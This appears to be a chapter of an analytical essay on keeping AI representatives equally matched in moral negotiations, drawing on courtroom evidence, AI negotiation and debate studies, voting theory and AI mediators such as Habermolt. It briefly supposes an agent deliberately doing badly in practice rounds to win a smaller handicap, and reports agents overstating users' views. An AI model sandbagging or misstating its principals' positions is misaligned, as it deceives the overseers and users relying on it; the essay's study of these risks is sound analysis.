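A designer who runs all the representatives can easily close much of the capability gap by giving every view a copy of the same model. But the copies may still defend some views better than others. The result may also depend on whether two equally matched representatives are both strong or both weak.

### How much a lawyer matters

Courts have a similar problem. A defence lawyer's skill should not decide whether the client goes to prison, but it is usually hard to tell how often it does, because lawyers and clients choose each other. Philadelphia created something close to an experiment in April 1993, when it began assigning every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the city's public defenders. Judges appointed private lawyers for the others.

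Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, compared outcomes for 3,157 of these defendants in cases from 1994 to 2005. They estimate that having a public defender instead of an appointed lawyer reduced the murder conviction rate by 19%, the chance of a life sentence by 62% and the expected time in prison by 24%.

These estimates are larger than the raw differences because many defendants changed lawyers. Only 59.2% of the public defenders' original clients still had a public defender at arraignment, and so did 15.5% of the people who were supposed to get an appointed lawyer. Life sentences went to 19.5% of the first group and 26.2% of the second. Dividing this gap by the difference in who actually had a public defender gives

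$$\frac{26.2 - 19.5}{0.592 - 0.155} \approx 15$$

percentage points. When Anderson and Heaton adjust for the characteristics of the defendants and their cases, the effect rises to 16 points, which is the 62% reduction.

The result for murder convictions is much less certain. The raw rates were 56.5% and 54.3%, and the same division gives a difference of only 5 points, which could easily be chance. The effect reaches 11 points, or 19%, only after the adjustments, and it is no longer statistically significant once Anderson and Heaton correct for the number of outcomes they tested. The effects on life sentences and expected prison time remain significant after that correction.

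Part of the advantage seems to have come from bargaining. Public defenders' clients were no less likely to be convicted of something, but they were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty. Anderson and Heaton suggest that many of them avoided a murder conviction by pleading guilty to a lesser charge.

In interviews, judges and lawyers said the immediate cause of the gap was that appointed lawyers prepared less. These lawyers got a flat $2,000 for preparing a case that went to trial and for the first half-day in court. The median preparation time in one set of federal murder cases was 436 hours, and at that level the fee would come to less than $5 an hour. Public defenders had salaries, worked in pairs, and had their own investigators and some money for expert witnesses.

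This is encouraging for anyone who wants to equalise AI representatives, because a designer can control money and preparation more easily than talent. But it also means giving both sides a qualified lawyer was not enough to make their representation equal.

### Copying the lawyer

Philadelphia could have paid for more public defenders, but they would still have differed from one another, since an office can't copy its most experienced lawyer. Anderson and Heaton cite research on a public defender's office in Nevada, where sentences were about 1.7% shorter for each extra year of experience the lawyer had.

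A designer can run one copy of a model for the utilitarian and another for the deontologist, give both the same context window and number of tokens, and pay only for the computing. This is a strong reply to the objection when one organisation runs every representative, because nobody then has to accept a gap in model strength. In Project Deal, the stronger model's effect on prices nearly disappeared when both sides used it.

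Even when every side uses the same model, one side can be represented better because its agent has better instructions. Every agent in the MIT competition ran on GPT-4o-mini (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., *Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025), so the differences between warm and aggressive agents came from their prompts. A designer who gives every view the same model must also decide who writes the prompts.

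If the person setting up the negotiation writes every agent's instructions herself, she may write better ones for the view she finds most sensible. If each view's supporters write their own, the view with the best prompt engineers has an advantage. As a compromise, supporters could supply the content and one team could turn it into instructions for all the agents.

Each team should get the same number of practice negotiations. The MIT entrants had five days to test their final prompts against other agents. If a utilitarian's team ran a thousand practice negotiations and a deontologist's team ran none, the first would probably learn which opening offers work and the second would have to guess, even if both had the same model and token limit in the actual negotiation.

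Equal word limits can also suit one view better than another. A utilitarian might need 200 words to report how many patients a policy would save, while a representative who thinks the hospital has asked the wrong question may need 500 to explain why. Giving both sides the same short context window helps whichever side has contradicted itself, because its earlier statements may no longer be in the context.

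Using equal models also doesn't remove the effects of speaking order and role. Carro and colleagues found in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* that the judge in turn-by-turn debates favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models, usually by far more than chance would explain. The second speaker could answer the first in every round and had the last word. Having both sides write at the same time removes this advantage.

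Roles are harder to equalise when one side wants a change and the other only has to refuse it. In the fundraising games of *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, changing the instructions of the agent holding the money might affect the outcome more than changing the other agent's appeal. The researchers suspect that some holders followed the order to keep the money more strictly than others, and that telling them to give what they judged reasonable could narrow the differences. The sentence in a moral representative's prompt that says when to concede may therefore need more care than the rest.

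### Training a model against its own copy

*Learning to Negotiate* uses copying to train a model to resolve moral conflicts. Its method has five steps:

1. Gemini 3 Pro writes 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposed personas. One persona might want to minimise costs, for example, while its opposite wants the highest quality.
2. Two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B take the two personas. One copy keeps learning, and the other is a frozen copy of the model as it currently stands.
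3. The copies take turns to speak, and each can use only the two most recent turns. After every turn, GPT-4o-mini judges whether they have agreed on one concrete plan. Reluctant surrender does not count.
4. If they agree within seven turns, the learning copy writes up the solution. GPT-4o-mini, now acting as a second judge, scores it from 0 to 5 with a rubric. If they fail to agree, the score is 0.
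5. The model repeats each dilemma eight times. Training makes it more likely to produce messages like those in the negotiations that scored above average, and less likely to produce messages like those in the rest.

The last step uses the formula

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of negotiation $i$, the mean and standard deviation are those of the eight scores, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose seven negotiations score 4 and one fails. Each success gets about +0.4 and the failure gets about −2.5, so the model learns mainly to avoid whatever led to deadlock.

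After training, the model's agreement rate on test dilemmas rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average negotiation shortened from 2.3 rounds to 1.9. GPT-5.2 rated the trained model better at resolving conflicts than the original Qwen in 57% of comparisons when the models always chose the most likely next word, and in 63% when they chose with some randomness. Against a version trained for the same goal without negotiating, the trained model won 68% and 73% of comparisons, respectively.

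The 57% could be due to chance, since it varied by about 10 points across three runs. The 63% was much steadier. The researchers also warn that agreeing faster may mean settling too early, and they did not measure how well the solutions served each persona.

That missing measurement matters because the two copies, though equally capable, have unequal positions. The learning copy always speaks first and writes the final text, which its opponent cannot correct. A summary can favour one side in small ways, for instance by stating one persona's demand as a commitment and the other's as a hope.

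One of the paper's examples shows how this might look. A therapist's client confesses to a crime that somebody else is in prison for. The agent that speaks first argues for protecting confidentiality, and the other argues for justice for the prisoner. They agree that the therapist should encourage the client to confess to the authorities, which, according to the final text, "ensures the innocent person is exonerated". But the client may refuse, in which case the therapist keeps the secret and the prisoner stays in jail. The first agent's goal is therefore met in every case, and the second's only if the client cooperates. The second agent proposed this plan itself, so the example doesn't prove that writing the text gave the first one an advantage. Rerunning it with the personas swapped would be a better test.

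The rubric also favours some moral views. It rewards expanding "Collective Agency", a combination of knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality, and gives the highest score to solutions that strengthen all four. Rigidity can earn a 0. A deontologist who holds that a doctor may never kill a patient would have to be rigid in some cases, and if she refused to agree to an exception, the negotiation would score 0 anyway. Self-play therefore cannot make the views equal when the reward already favours those that allow easy compromise.

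The rubric's scores are not very reliable either. The researchers had GPT-5.2 score 100 solutions that GPT-4o-mini had already scored. The two judges gave the same score 28% of the time, and their scores correlated at only 0.24. GPT-5.2 agreed with itself 91% of the time when it scored the solutions again. The researchers reply that training only needs the judges to rank solutions in the same order, and on average GPT-5.2 did give higher scores to the solutions that GPT-4o-mini preferred. But with a correlation this weak, the two judges would often disagree about which of two negotiations was better.

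The experiment's personas also limit its usefulness as a model for a moral parliament. Only one of the 50 in the training set mentions a moral theory by name, and that one only requires the agent to base its plan on some philosophy, "like Stoicism or Utilitarianism". Most of the others are styles of working, such as following a strict plan or improvising. Even the pair that found it hardest to agree, an agent that wanted a perfectly orderly plan and one that wanted some randomness in it, agreed 82.5% of the time. Agents negotiating over abortion would presumably find it harder to agree.

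### The swap test

Designers can check whether the representatives are equal by running the negotiation again with the models swapped between the views. A court couldn't do this with a murder trial, because the jury would already have heard the case, but an AI model can start again with no memory of the first run.

Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that views A and B are dividing a budget of 100. A gets 70 when its representative has the stronger model and 45 when it has the weaker one. The average is

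$$\frac{70 + 45}{2} = 57.5$$

and half the difference between the two results is 12.5. So A gets 57.5 on average, and having the stronger model moves the result 12.5 in either direction. The average looks like a fair estimate of what A would get from equally matched representatives.

Now suppose the designer checks this by giving both sides the same model. A gets 62 when both representatives are strong and 50 when both are weak:

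| A's share of the budget | B has the stronger model | B has the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| A has the stronger model | 62 | 70 |
| A has the weaker model | 45 | 50 |

The representatives are equal at both 62 and 50, so equality alone does not determine the answer. The designer also has to choose a level of capability.

The table shows why the two results with equal representatives differ. If both sides start with the weaker model, upgrading A's representative gains A 20, while upgrading B's gains B only 5. View A benefits more from a capable representative. Its best arguments may be good but hard to find, in which case 62 is closer to what A deserves. Alternatively, the stronger model may agree with A, or A's case may rely on tricks that only a strong model can perform, in which case 50 may be closer.

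Choosing the strongest model available is a reasonable default, because a representative that misses the best argument for its view can't represent that view fairly. Testing more models would show how far to trust this default. If A's share is 50, 62, 63 and 63 with four models of increasing strength, the choice of model hardly matters from the second one up. If it is 50, 62, 71 and 79, a designer who stops at the second model has no good reason to treat 62 as the fair division. She should also try strong models from different developers, in case one model is biased toward A.

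A single swap can mislead because the same models may reach different results each time. If A's share typically varies by 10 points between identical runs, an estimate of the model effect from one run of each arrangement could be off by about 14 points. Ten runs of each would reduce that error to between 4 and 5 points. Where speaking order matters, half of the runs should reverse it. Carro and colleagues could not reverse the order of their turn-by-turn debates afterward, because the second speaker's replies would make no sense if they came first.

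When the result is a verdict instead of a share, a designer can use a simpler rule. If the stronger model wins both times, she should report that the negotiation has no usable result instead of announcing the first verdict.

### Random assignment and handicaps

Some designers won't be able to give every representative the same model, for instance because supporters of one view insist on a model that runs on their own computers. The designers could then assign the available models at random. This is fair in advance, because each view has the same chance of getting the better model, but it doesn't make any single result more accurate.

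In the earlier budget example from bargaining theory, A has a credence of 0.6, B has 0.4, and a better agent doubles its side's weight. A's project should get 60, but it gets 75 if A is assigned the better agent and 43 if B is. Over many negotiations the average is about 59, close to the correct share, but every individual result is off by at least 15. Random assignment is therefore much more useful for many small decisions than for one large one.

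Philadelphia shows how unsatisfying this kind of fairness can be. The assignment of lawyers favoured nobody in advance, but Anderson and Heaton estimate that a defendant's chance of life in prison was roughly 26% with an appointed lawyer and 10% with a public defender. They quote Robert Jackson, then US Attorney General, objecting to punishments that depend on "a purely fortuitous circumstance". He meant differences between judges, but the objection applies equally to lawyers. With AI representatives, it is usually better to run the negotiation twice, swapping the representatives the second time, than to pick one assignment at random.

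A designer could instead handicap the stronger side. Limiting how much it can write has worked at least once, in the experiment where AI models limited to human length and speed tied with coached debaters rather than beating them. Limiting reasoning time is less promising. Extra reasoning has not reliably helped models bargain, so taking it away may not weaken them much.

To set the right handicap, a designer must know how large the advantage is, and a single number may not describe it. In the swap test above, the stronger model was worth 12.5 on average, so the designer might subtract 12.5 from the side using it. But against a weak opponent it was worth 20 to A and 5 to B. The adjustment would leave A with 57.5 whichever side has the stronger model, even though A gets 50 when both sides use the weaker model and 62 when both use the stronger one. A handicap measured on one topic or in one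 role may be even less accurate in another. An agent, or the people who prompt it, could also deliberately do badly in the practice rounds to get a smaller handicap.

Handicapping the stronger agent can also make everyone worse off. For example, a word limit may keep it from explaining a compromise that would suit both sides. Giving the weaker side more preparation or a better model avoids this loss, so a designer should try that first and restrict the stronger agent only if it fails.

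### When clients bring their own agents

All of these remedies are easier if one organisation controls the representatives. When people send their own agents, many will want an advantage, and even if their models are equal, their resources may not be. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) points out that people can differ in the number of agents they have as well as the quality. A wealthy client who must use the same model as everyone else could still run a hundred copies to research the other side and rehearse the negotiation.

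*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes two remedies from other researchers. One is a baseline service that would give everybody access to a decent agent. The other is a system of credentials that would let an agent deal only with agents of similar capability. The paper says a solution "is not likely to come easily".

A baseline service would help most where people now have no agent or a very bad one. It would set a minimum strength for representatives without limiting how much stronger an opponent could be, and the result depends on that gap. It could still protect people from the worst outcomes, such as accepting a deal that is bad by their own standards.

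Credentials make more sense in a market than in moral negotiation. Someone selling a bicycle can refuse to deal with a much stronger agent and find another buyer. But if a town is deciding whether its hospital should offer assisted dying, the people who object can't choose other neighbours to negotiate with. The town could instead admit only representatives that meet a common standard, but someone would have to test them, and a test of general ability might miss differences in negotiating skill.

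*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* leaves open whether inequality between agents is worse than the inequalities people already live with. Someone who could never afford a good advocate may do better with a mediocre agent against an excellent one than she would alone. That is a good reason to let her use an agent, but it does little to justify trusting the result as a guide to what is right, because the stronger agent still has its advantage.

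### A lean that every copy shares

Giving everyone the same model makes the representatives equally capable, but if that model favours a view, every representative favours it too. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did much worse when they had to argue against their own beliefs. If a designer gave both sides a copy of GPT-4o, one copy would probably argue for a position the model accepts and the other against it. Swapping the copies would not expose this imbalance, since they are identical.

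She could run the negotiation several times, each time using a different model to represent both sides, and average the results. Suppose A's fair share is 55, and three models lean towards A by 5, towards A by 3 and towards B by 2. They give A 60, 58 and 53, so the average is 57, which is closer to 55 than two of the three results. But if the models learned from similar texts and all lean towards A by about 5, the average will be about 60 however many she uses, and their agreement will make that wrong answer look more reliable.

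Some views may also be harder to argue for, whichever model represents them. Whether a designer should correct this depends on why the view is hard to defend. If the view is confused, helping its representative until the view wins half the time would throw away useful information. But the same losing record can also occur because the training data contain little of the tradition behind the view, in which case the representative needs better sources.

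People who hold a view can help test whether an agent represents it well. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test" in 2011, in which someone tries to explain an opposing position well enough to convince its supporters that she is one of them. Before a negotiation, Confucian scholars could read the Confucian representative's answers about the case, mixed with answers by other Confucian scholars, and try to pick out the machine's. If they can, the representative needs more work before anyone draws conclusions from its defeats. Even a representative that passes may concede too much when bargaining, because the test only checks whether it can explain the view.

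## Can the rules make skill matter less?

Rules can remove much of a better negotiator's advantage. But someone still has to state each view's preferences for a calculation, or propose the options for a vote, and skill can still matter in those tasks. The rules that are hardest to exploit also tend to miss good compromises.

### Calculating the bargain

A designer could skip the negotiation. Each agent would rate every option by its view's standards, and a computer would find the Nash solution weighted by the credences. An agent would then gain nothing from patience, bluffing or a bold opening offer, but it could still gain by misreporting how quickly its ratings rise from worse options to better ones.

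Suppose views A and B again divide a budget of 100, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, but both projects now have diminishing returns. The value of each project is the square root of the money spent on it. Each representative can report this honestly or claim that returns are constant. The table gives A's share first.

| | B reports honestly | B claims steady returns |
|---|---|---|
| A reports honestly | 60–40 | 43–57 |
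| A claims steady returns | 75–25 | 60–40 |

Each side does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does. If both exaggerate, they are back at 60 and 40. If only B exaggerates, it gets 57, the same as it got in the earlier example by having an agent with twice the bargaining weight.

*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) cites earlier proofs that Nash's rule rewards this kind of exaggeration even when everyone knows which outcomes each party prefers. When the parties can also lie about which outcomes they prefer, they may settle on one agreement when another would have been better for all of them. Kıbrıs shows that some combinations of lies still lead to efficient agreements. But in those cases each party has found its best reply to the others' reports, which a weak agent may fail to do.

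Lies about a moral theory are especially hard to catch, because no records show how much an extra unit of money is worth to a deontologist. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every theory ranks gambles consistently enough for such values to be expressed as numbers. They admit that some theories don't, and that they don't know how to adapt the method to those theories. Anyone who assigns numbers to one of those theories has to invent some of the numbers.

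Adding an option can also change the result, even if nobody would choose it. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Abdullah has four grant applications. He divides his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

| Proposal | Value if all sentient animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
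| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

Suppose he has equal credence in the two theories, and the fallback gives each theory the worst result on the list by its own standards. Without the rat study, the disease programme wins. It gains 5 on one theory and 9 on the other, a product of 45. The other two proposals each gain nothing on one theory, so their products are 0. The rat study lowers the first theory's fallback from 10 to −50. Cash then has a product of 60 × 10 = 600 and the disease programme only 65 × 9 = 585, so cash wins. An agent for the humans-only theory could therefore gain by proposing an experiment it does not want.

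Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to set the fallback without counting any option that is worse than another on every theory. That would exclude the rat study, but not a version of it worth 10.1 on the humans-only theory, since no other proposal scores that high there. Setting the fallback before anyone proposes an option is safer.

A calculation also cannot generate new options. It could have selected the malaria nets that suited both of Jane's theories only if somebody had put them on the list.

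### Voting by lottery

Newberry and Ord tentatively prefer proportional chances voting. Under this rule, the delegates negotiate and vote, and each option then wins with a probability equal to its share of the vote. In Kira's dinner, the linguine and curry sides both have a reason to try to win over the 20 delegates who forbid pork but accept either of the other dishes.

| Who wins over the 20 no-pork delegates | Votes for pie, linguine and curry | Winner if most votes win | Chances under the lottery |
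|---|---|---|---|
| The linguine side | 40, 50, 10 | Linguine | 40%, 50%, 10% |
| The curry side | 40, 30, 30 | Pork pie | 40%, 30%, 30% |

If the option with the most votes wins, these 20 delegates decide the result. When the curry side persuades them, curry wins, even though it is the one dish their rule forbids. Under the lottery, the same persuasion only moves 20 percentage points of probability from linguine to curry, and the pie has a 40% chance either way.

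Compared with plurality voting, the lottery reduces the effect of skill in close contests and increases it in lopsided ones. Under the lottery, each delegate adds one percentage point to a view's chance of winning. Under plurality voting, a single delegate can decide the outcome or make no difference. If the no-pork delegates divide evenly between linguine and curry, the pie and the linguine tie at 40, and an agent that wins over one more delegate decides the dinner. But if a view has 70 of the 100 votes and a skilled opponent takes 10 of them, the view still wins under plurality voting, while its chance under the lottery falls from 70% to 60%.

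Newberry and Ord would have the delegates believe that a lottery decides the vote, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. Bostrom had already suggested this in 2009, to avoid "the cost of the randomization". But under that rule, persuading the no-pork delegates again has an all-or-nothing effect. Today's AI agents may also have read about the trick, since Bostrom described it on a public blog.

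### What a lottery can and cannot prevent

A lottery can also remove the reward for lying on a ballot. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) describes a rule that puts everyone's ballot in a hat, draws one and adopts its first choice. A ballot has no effect unless it is drawn, and then it decides the outcome, so nobody can gain by putting anything but her true favourite first. Economists call such a rule strategy-proof. Proportional chances voting gives each option the same probability of winning as Gibbard's rule does, although Newberry and Ord's delegates may first agree to vote for a compromise.

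Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule based on rankings without ties is a random mixture of rules that let a single voter determine the outcome and rules that restrict the outcome to two fixed options. He thought such rules were "grossly defective" ways for a community to decide, and concluded that preventing strategic voting requires giving up far too much.

One of his examples of an unattractive rule would work surprisingly well against persuasion in Kira's case. The rule draws two options at random and lets the majority choose between them. The pie loses to either alternative by 60 to 40. Linguine beats curry by at least 70 to 30, because the human-welfare delegates prefer it too. Linguine therefore has a two-thirds chance of being chosen and curry has a one-third chance, no matter who persuades the no-pork delegates. But a clever delegate could gain under this rule by adding options.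 If the curry side proposed a second, nearly identical curry, the chance of a curry dinner would rise from a third to a half.

A strategy-proof rule can miss a compromise that both sides would prefer. Suppose two theories each score their own favourite option 1, the other's favourite 0, and a compromise 0.7. With equal credences and honest ballots, drawing one ballot at random gives each theory an average of 0.5, less than the 0.7 each would get from the compromise. Gibbard showed that when there are at least three options, a strategy-proof rule can avoid all such losses only by letting one fixed voter decide everything.

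*The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance* (Barbera, 1977) proves that a rule that gives chance only a limited role and respects unanimous votes is either open to manipulation or a dictatorship.

Ties, such as the one in the no-pork delegates' preferences, cause a further problem. A designer could split an indifferent delegate's vote equally between its favourites. Kira's chances would then be 40% for the pie, 40% for linguine and 20% for curry, and courting the no-pork delegates would achieve nothing. But suppose a parliament has only two delegates, one equally happy with X or Y and the other preferring X. Splitting the first delegate's vote gives Y a 25% chance, although X would be better for one delegate and no worse for the other. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no way of handling ties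 keeps the hat rule both efficient and strategy-proof.

These theorems are about misreported preferences. They offer no protection against an agent that persuades other delegates to sincerely change their votes, and AI models may differ most in this ability to persuade.

Leaving a moral choice to chance also means that an option almost everyone rejects could win, as Newberry and Ord acknowledge. If a hospital used the lottery for 20 separate decisions, each with one option that only 5% of the delegates supported, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one of those options would win. The hospital could exclude options with less than 10% support, but then losing a single vote would eliminate an option with exactly 10%, like Kira's curry.

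Parties can share a divisible resource instead of drawing lots for it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations between two causes would be just as happy to let a weighted coin toss decide which cause gets the whole sum. But a hospital with only one ventilator can't divide it between patients.

### Replacing the negotiation with a mediator

A designer could also keep the representatives from making offers to each other, and have a mediator look for common ground. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known system of this kind, the Habermas Machine, in 2024. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes how it works. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these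 predictions to simulate an election and shows the members the leading statements. The members rank these statements and criticise the winner. The system then writes revised versions, and the members vote again.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's, and that the machine's statements reflected dissenting opinions, not just the majority view.

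Nobody in this procedure can bluff or wear down an opponent, which removes several advantages that agents have in direct negotiation. A member who writes a clearer opinion may still have more influence on the draft. The two models also have a great deal of influence. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the system infers people's preferences over the candidate statements from earlier participants' rankings, while other systems ask for them directly. If it badly predicts the preferences of people with an unusual moral outlook, statements that would suit them may never reach the final vote.

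A mediator that looks for agreement may also hide a disagreement that people ought to face. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's (2025) argument that Habermas himself did not make consensus the goal of deliberation. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* notes that different instructions could make the machine describe where people disagree. Describing the disagreement would be more honest when a moral conflict has no good compromise, but the group would still need another way to decide.

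### Agents that write and rank

Low and colleagues go further with Habermolt, a platform where agents take the place of the people in the group. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It can then join a discussion in her absence, write an opinion for her, propose a consensus statement and rank everyone's proposals. The platform picks the winner with the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs and can find a winner even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and the platform then recalculates the result.

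The agents never speak to each other, so they cannot threaten one another or trade concessions. The drawback is that this rules out trades across questions, such as the one in which one of Jenny's two theories gave way on killing and the other on charity. Skill can still matter, because users may connect their own agent, running on a different model, and each agent can read all the opinions before it drafts a statement. An agent with a better model might therefore find the wording that wins. It could also find a compromise that suits more people, which is a use of skill worth keeping.

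When Low and colleagues wrote their paper, Habermolt had 159 agents, which had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. The agents often sounded alike. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, opinions within a discussion averaged 0.745 when agents wrote them unprompted and 0.649 when they were based on an interview about the topic, though only 33 opinions were based on interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with the same words. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike. Even a fair vote doesn't make an agent a good representative if it falls back on its model's opinion.

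Low and colleagues also worried that agents that both write and rank statements would write them to win the ranking. They compared Habermolt with nine other methods on ten discussions. In some of those methods, a model wrote the candidate statements and the agents only ranked them. Two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, estimated which statements users would prefer and scored from 1 to 5 how easily a policymaker could act on them. The table shows three of the methods. The preference figures show how often a method beat a simple summary by a single model.

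| Method | Preferred to the simple summary (OpenAI judge, Anthropic judge) | Ease of acting on it (same judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's agents write and rank | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| One model writes, with orders to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |
| One model writes 15 candidates, agents rank them | 24%, 36% | 2.3, 1.8 |

Separating the writing from the ranking did not help. Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both highly representative and easy to act on, because naming an institution or a deadline puts some people off. But this conclusion rests mostly on the OpenAI judge's ratings. The Anthropic judge rated the specific statements almost as representative as Habermolt's and much easier to act on. Both sets of ratings were made without asking the users, so bland statements may be less necessary than they seem.

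Low and Duys compare their process to a popularity contest that rewards statements nobody objects to. They say that someone could game it by sending several agents, or by making an agent's position more extreme to pull the result towards her own view. Even the interview can affect the outcome. A parent leans towards banning social media for under-15s if the agent asks how worried she is about children's mental health online, but leans against a ban if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

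Users could correct such errors, but of the 91 people whose Habermolt agent had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. In a small sample of complaints, a common problem was that the agent had stated a view too strongly. One user changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. If agents overstate people's views without being told to, the group may look more divided than it is.

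### Speaking order and blind judging

Speaking order is one of the easier advantages to remove. A random order is fair in advance, but if the designer can repeat the debate, she should balance the orders instead. Four delegates can speak in 24 different orders, but these four are enough:

1. A, B, D, C
2. B, C, A, D
3. C, D, B, A
4. D, A, C, B

Across the debates, each delegate speaks once in every position and directly after each of the others exactly once. Whom a delegate follows matters because some models readily adopt the verdict they have just heard. Balancing the order doesn't prevent any compromises, but it requires four debates instead of one. Having everyone write at the same time takes less computation, but no delegate can then improve on a proposal that another has just made.

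A late proposal can be at a disadvantage too, because the agents have already ranked the others. Habermolt places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider it. This is a sensible default, but a statement that most agents would have ranked first is ranked too low at first.

Blinding the judge, by hiding which model, client or company produced each argument, stops it from favouring a famous model or a powerful client, but the writing itself can still affect the judge. Low and colleagues at first used only the OpenAI judge and found that the results depended considerably on which model had written each statement. They then had one model write all the new statements and used two judges that had written none of them. The judges compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted only the verdicts that stayed the same.

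A designer could have one model rewrite every argument in the same plain style before the judge reads it. This would reduce the advantage of eloquence, but the rewrite might lose a careful distinction in the original. Rewriting also cannot hide the moral view itself, so a judge that leans towards utilitarianism will recognise a utilitarian argument without knowing who wrote it.

### Guaranteeing each view a minimum

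A designer can also limit how much any view can lose. In the budget example, A's fair share is 60 and B's is 40. Suppose the rules guarantee each project half of its fair share, so A has 30 and B has 20 before the agents start negotiating. If B's agent has twice the normal weight, it gets 29 of the remaining 50 and A gets 21. A ends up with 51 instead of the 43 it would have without the guarantee, because guaranteeing half of each fair share halves the effect of skill.

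The kind of guarantee matters, because guaranteeing each moral view a share of the resources can produce a result that is worse on both views. In a case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mine shaft and 20 canaries in another. Using all the available bricks to block one shaft saves every animal in it and drowns those in the other. Blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. Blocking each shaft partway washes debris into both and kills all the animals. One moral view counts a canary as much as a giraffe, so it favors blocking the canaries' shaft. The other counts a canary a quarter as much, so it favors the giraffes' shaft. If each view is guaranteed half the bricks and they go to the shaft it favors, every animal dies, which is the worst possible result on both views.

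It would be better to guarantee each view at least as much value as a fair coin toss between the two shafts would give it. Measured in giraffes saved, that is 15 on the first view and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither shaft is worth 18 on the first view and 9 on the second, so it meets both guarantees.

But a guarantee of value depends on the values that agents state, which a skilled agent can exaggerate. A guarantee of resources is harder to manipulate. The representatives could still avoid the disaster in the mine by agreeing to give up their shares of the bricks, but the weaker agent would then have to recognise a good reason to give up its share and resist a bad one.

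A minimum can also become a veto. If a theory's representative can reject any option below a minimum that it sets itself, it can set that minimum high enough to block every option except its favourite. Someone other than the representatives should therefore set the minimums before the negotiation begins.

### Searching first, then choosing

A designer could separate finding new options from dividing the gains. The agents would discuss and propose any options they like, and a fixed rule would then choose among the proposals. The discussion would keep much of the benefit of negotiation, and the rule would limit what a strong agent could take.

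Consider again the two equally credible theories with a compromise worth 0.7 to each. With fallbacks of zero, the compromise has a Nash product of 0.49. Suppose B's agent is far more inventive and proposes dozens of options that suit its own theory. One of these can replace the compromise only if its product is higher. Since no option is worth more than 1 to B, the winner must be worth more than 0.49 to A:

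$$u_A \, u_B > 0.49 \quad \text{and} \quad u_B \le 1 \quad \text{imply} \quad u_A > 0.49$$

In an open negotiation, a strong enough agent might have pushed A much closer to zero. B's agent can still gain by proposing options that A's agent is too weak to match, but A keeps at least 70% of what the compromise was worth to it.

This protection holds only if the scores are honest and the fallbacks are fixed in advance. People who understand each theory could score the proposals after the agents have finished, without knowing which agent made each one. Careful scoring takes time, so the rules should limit how many options each side may submit.
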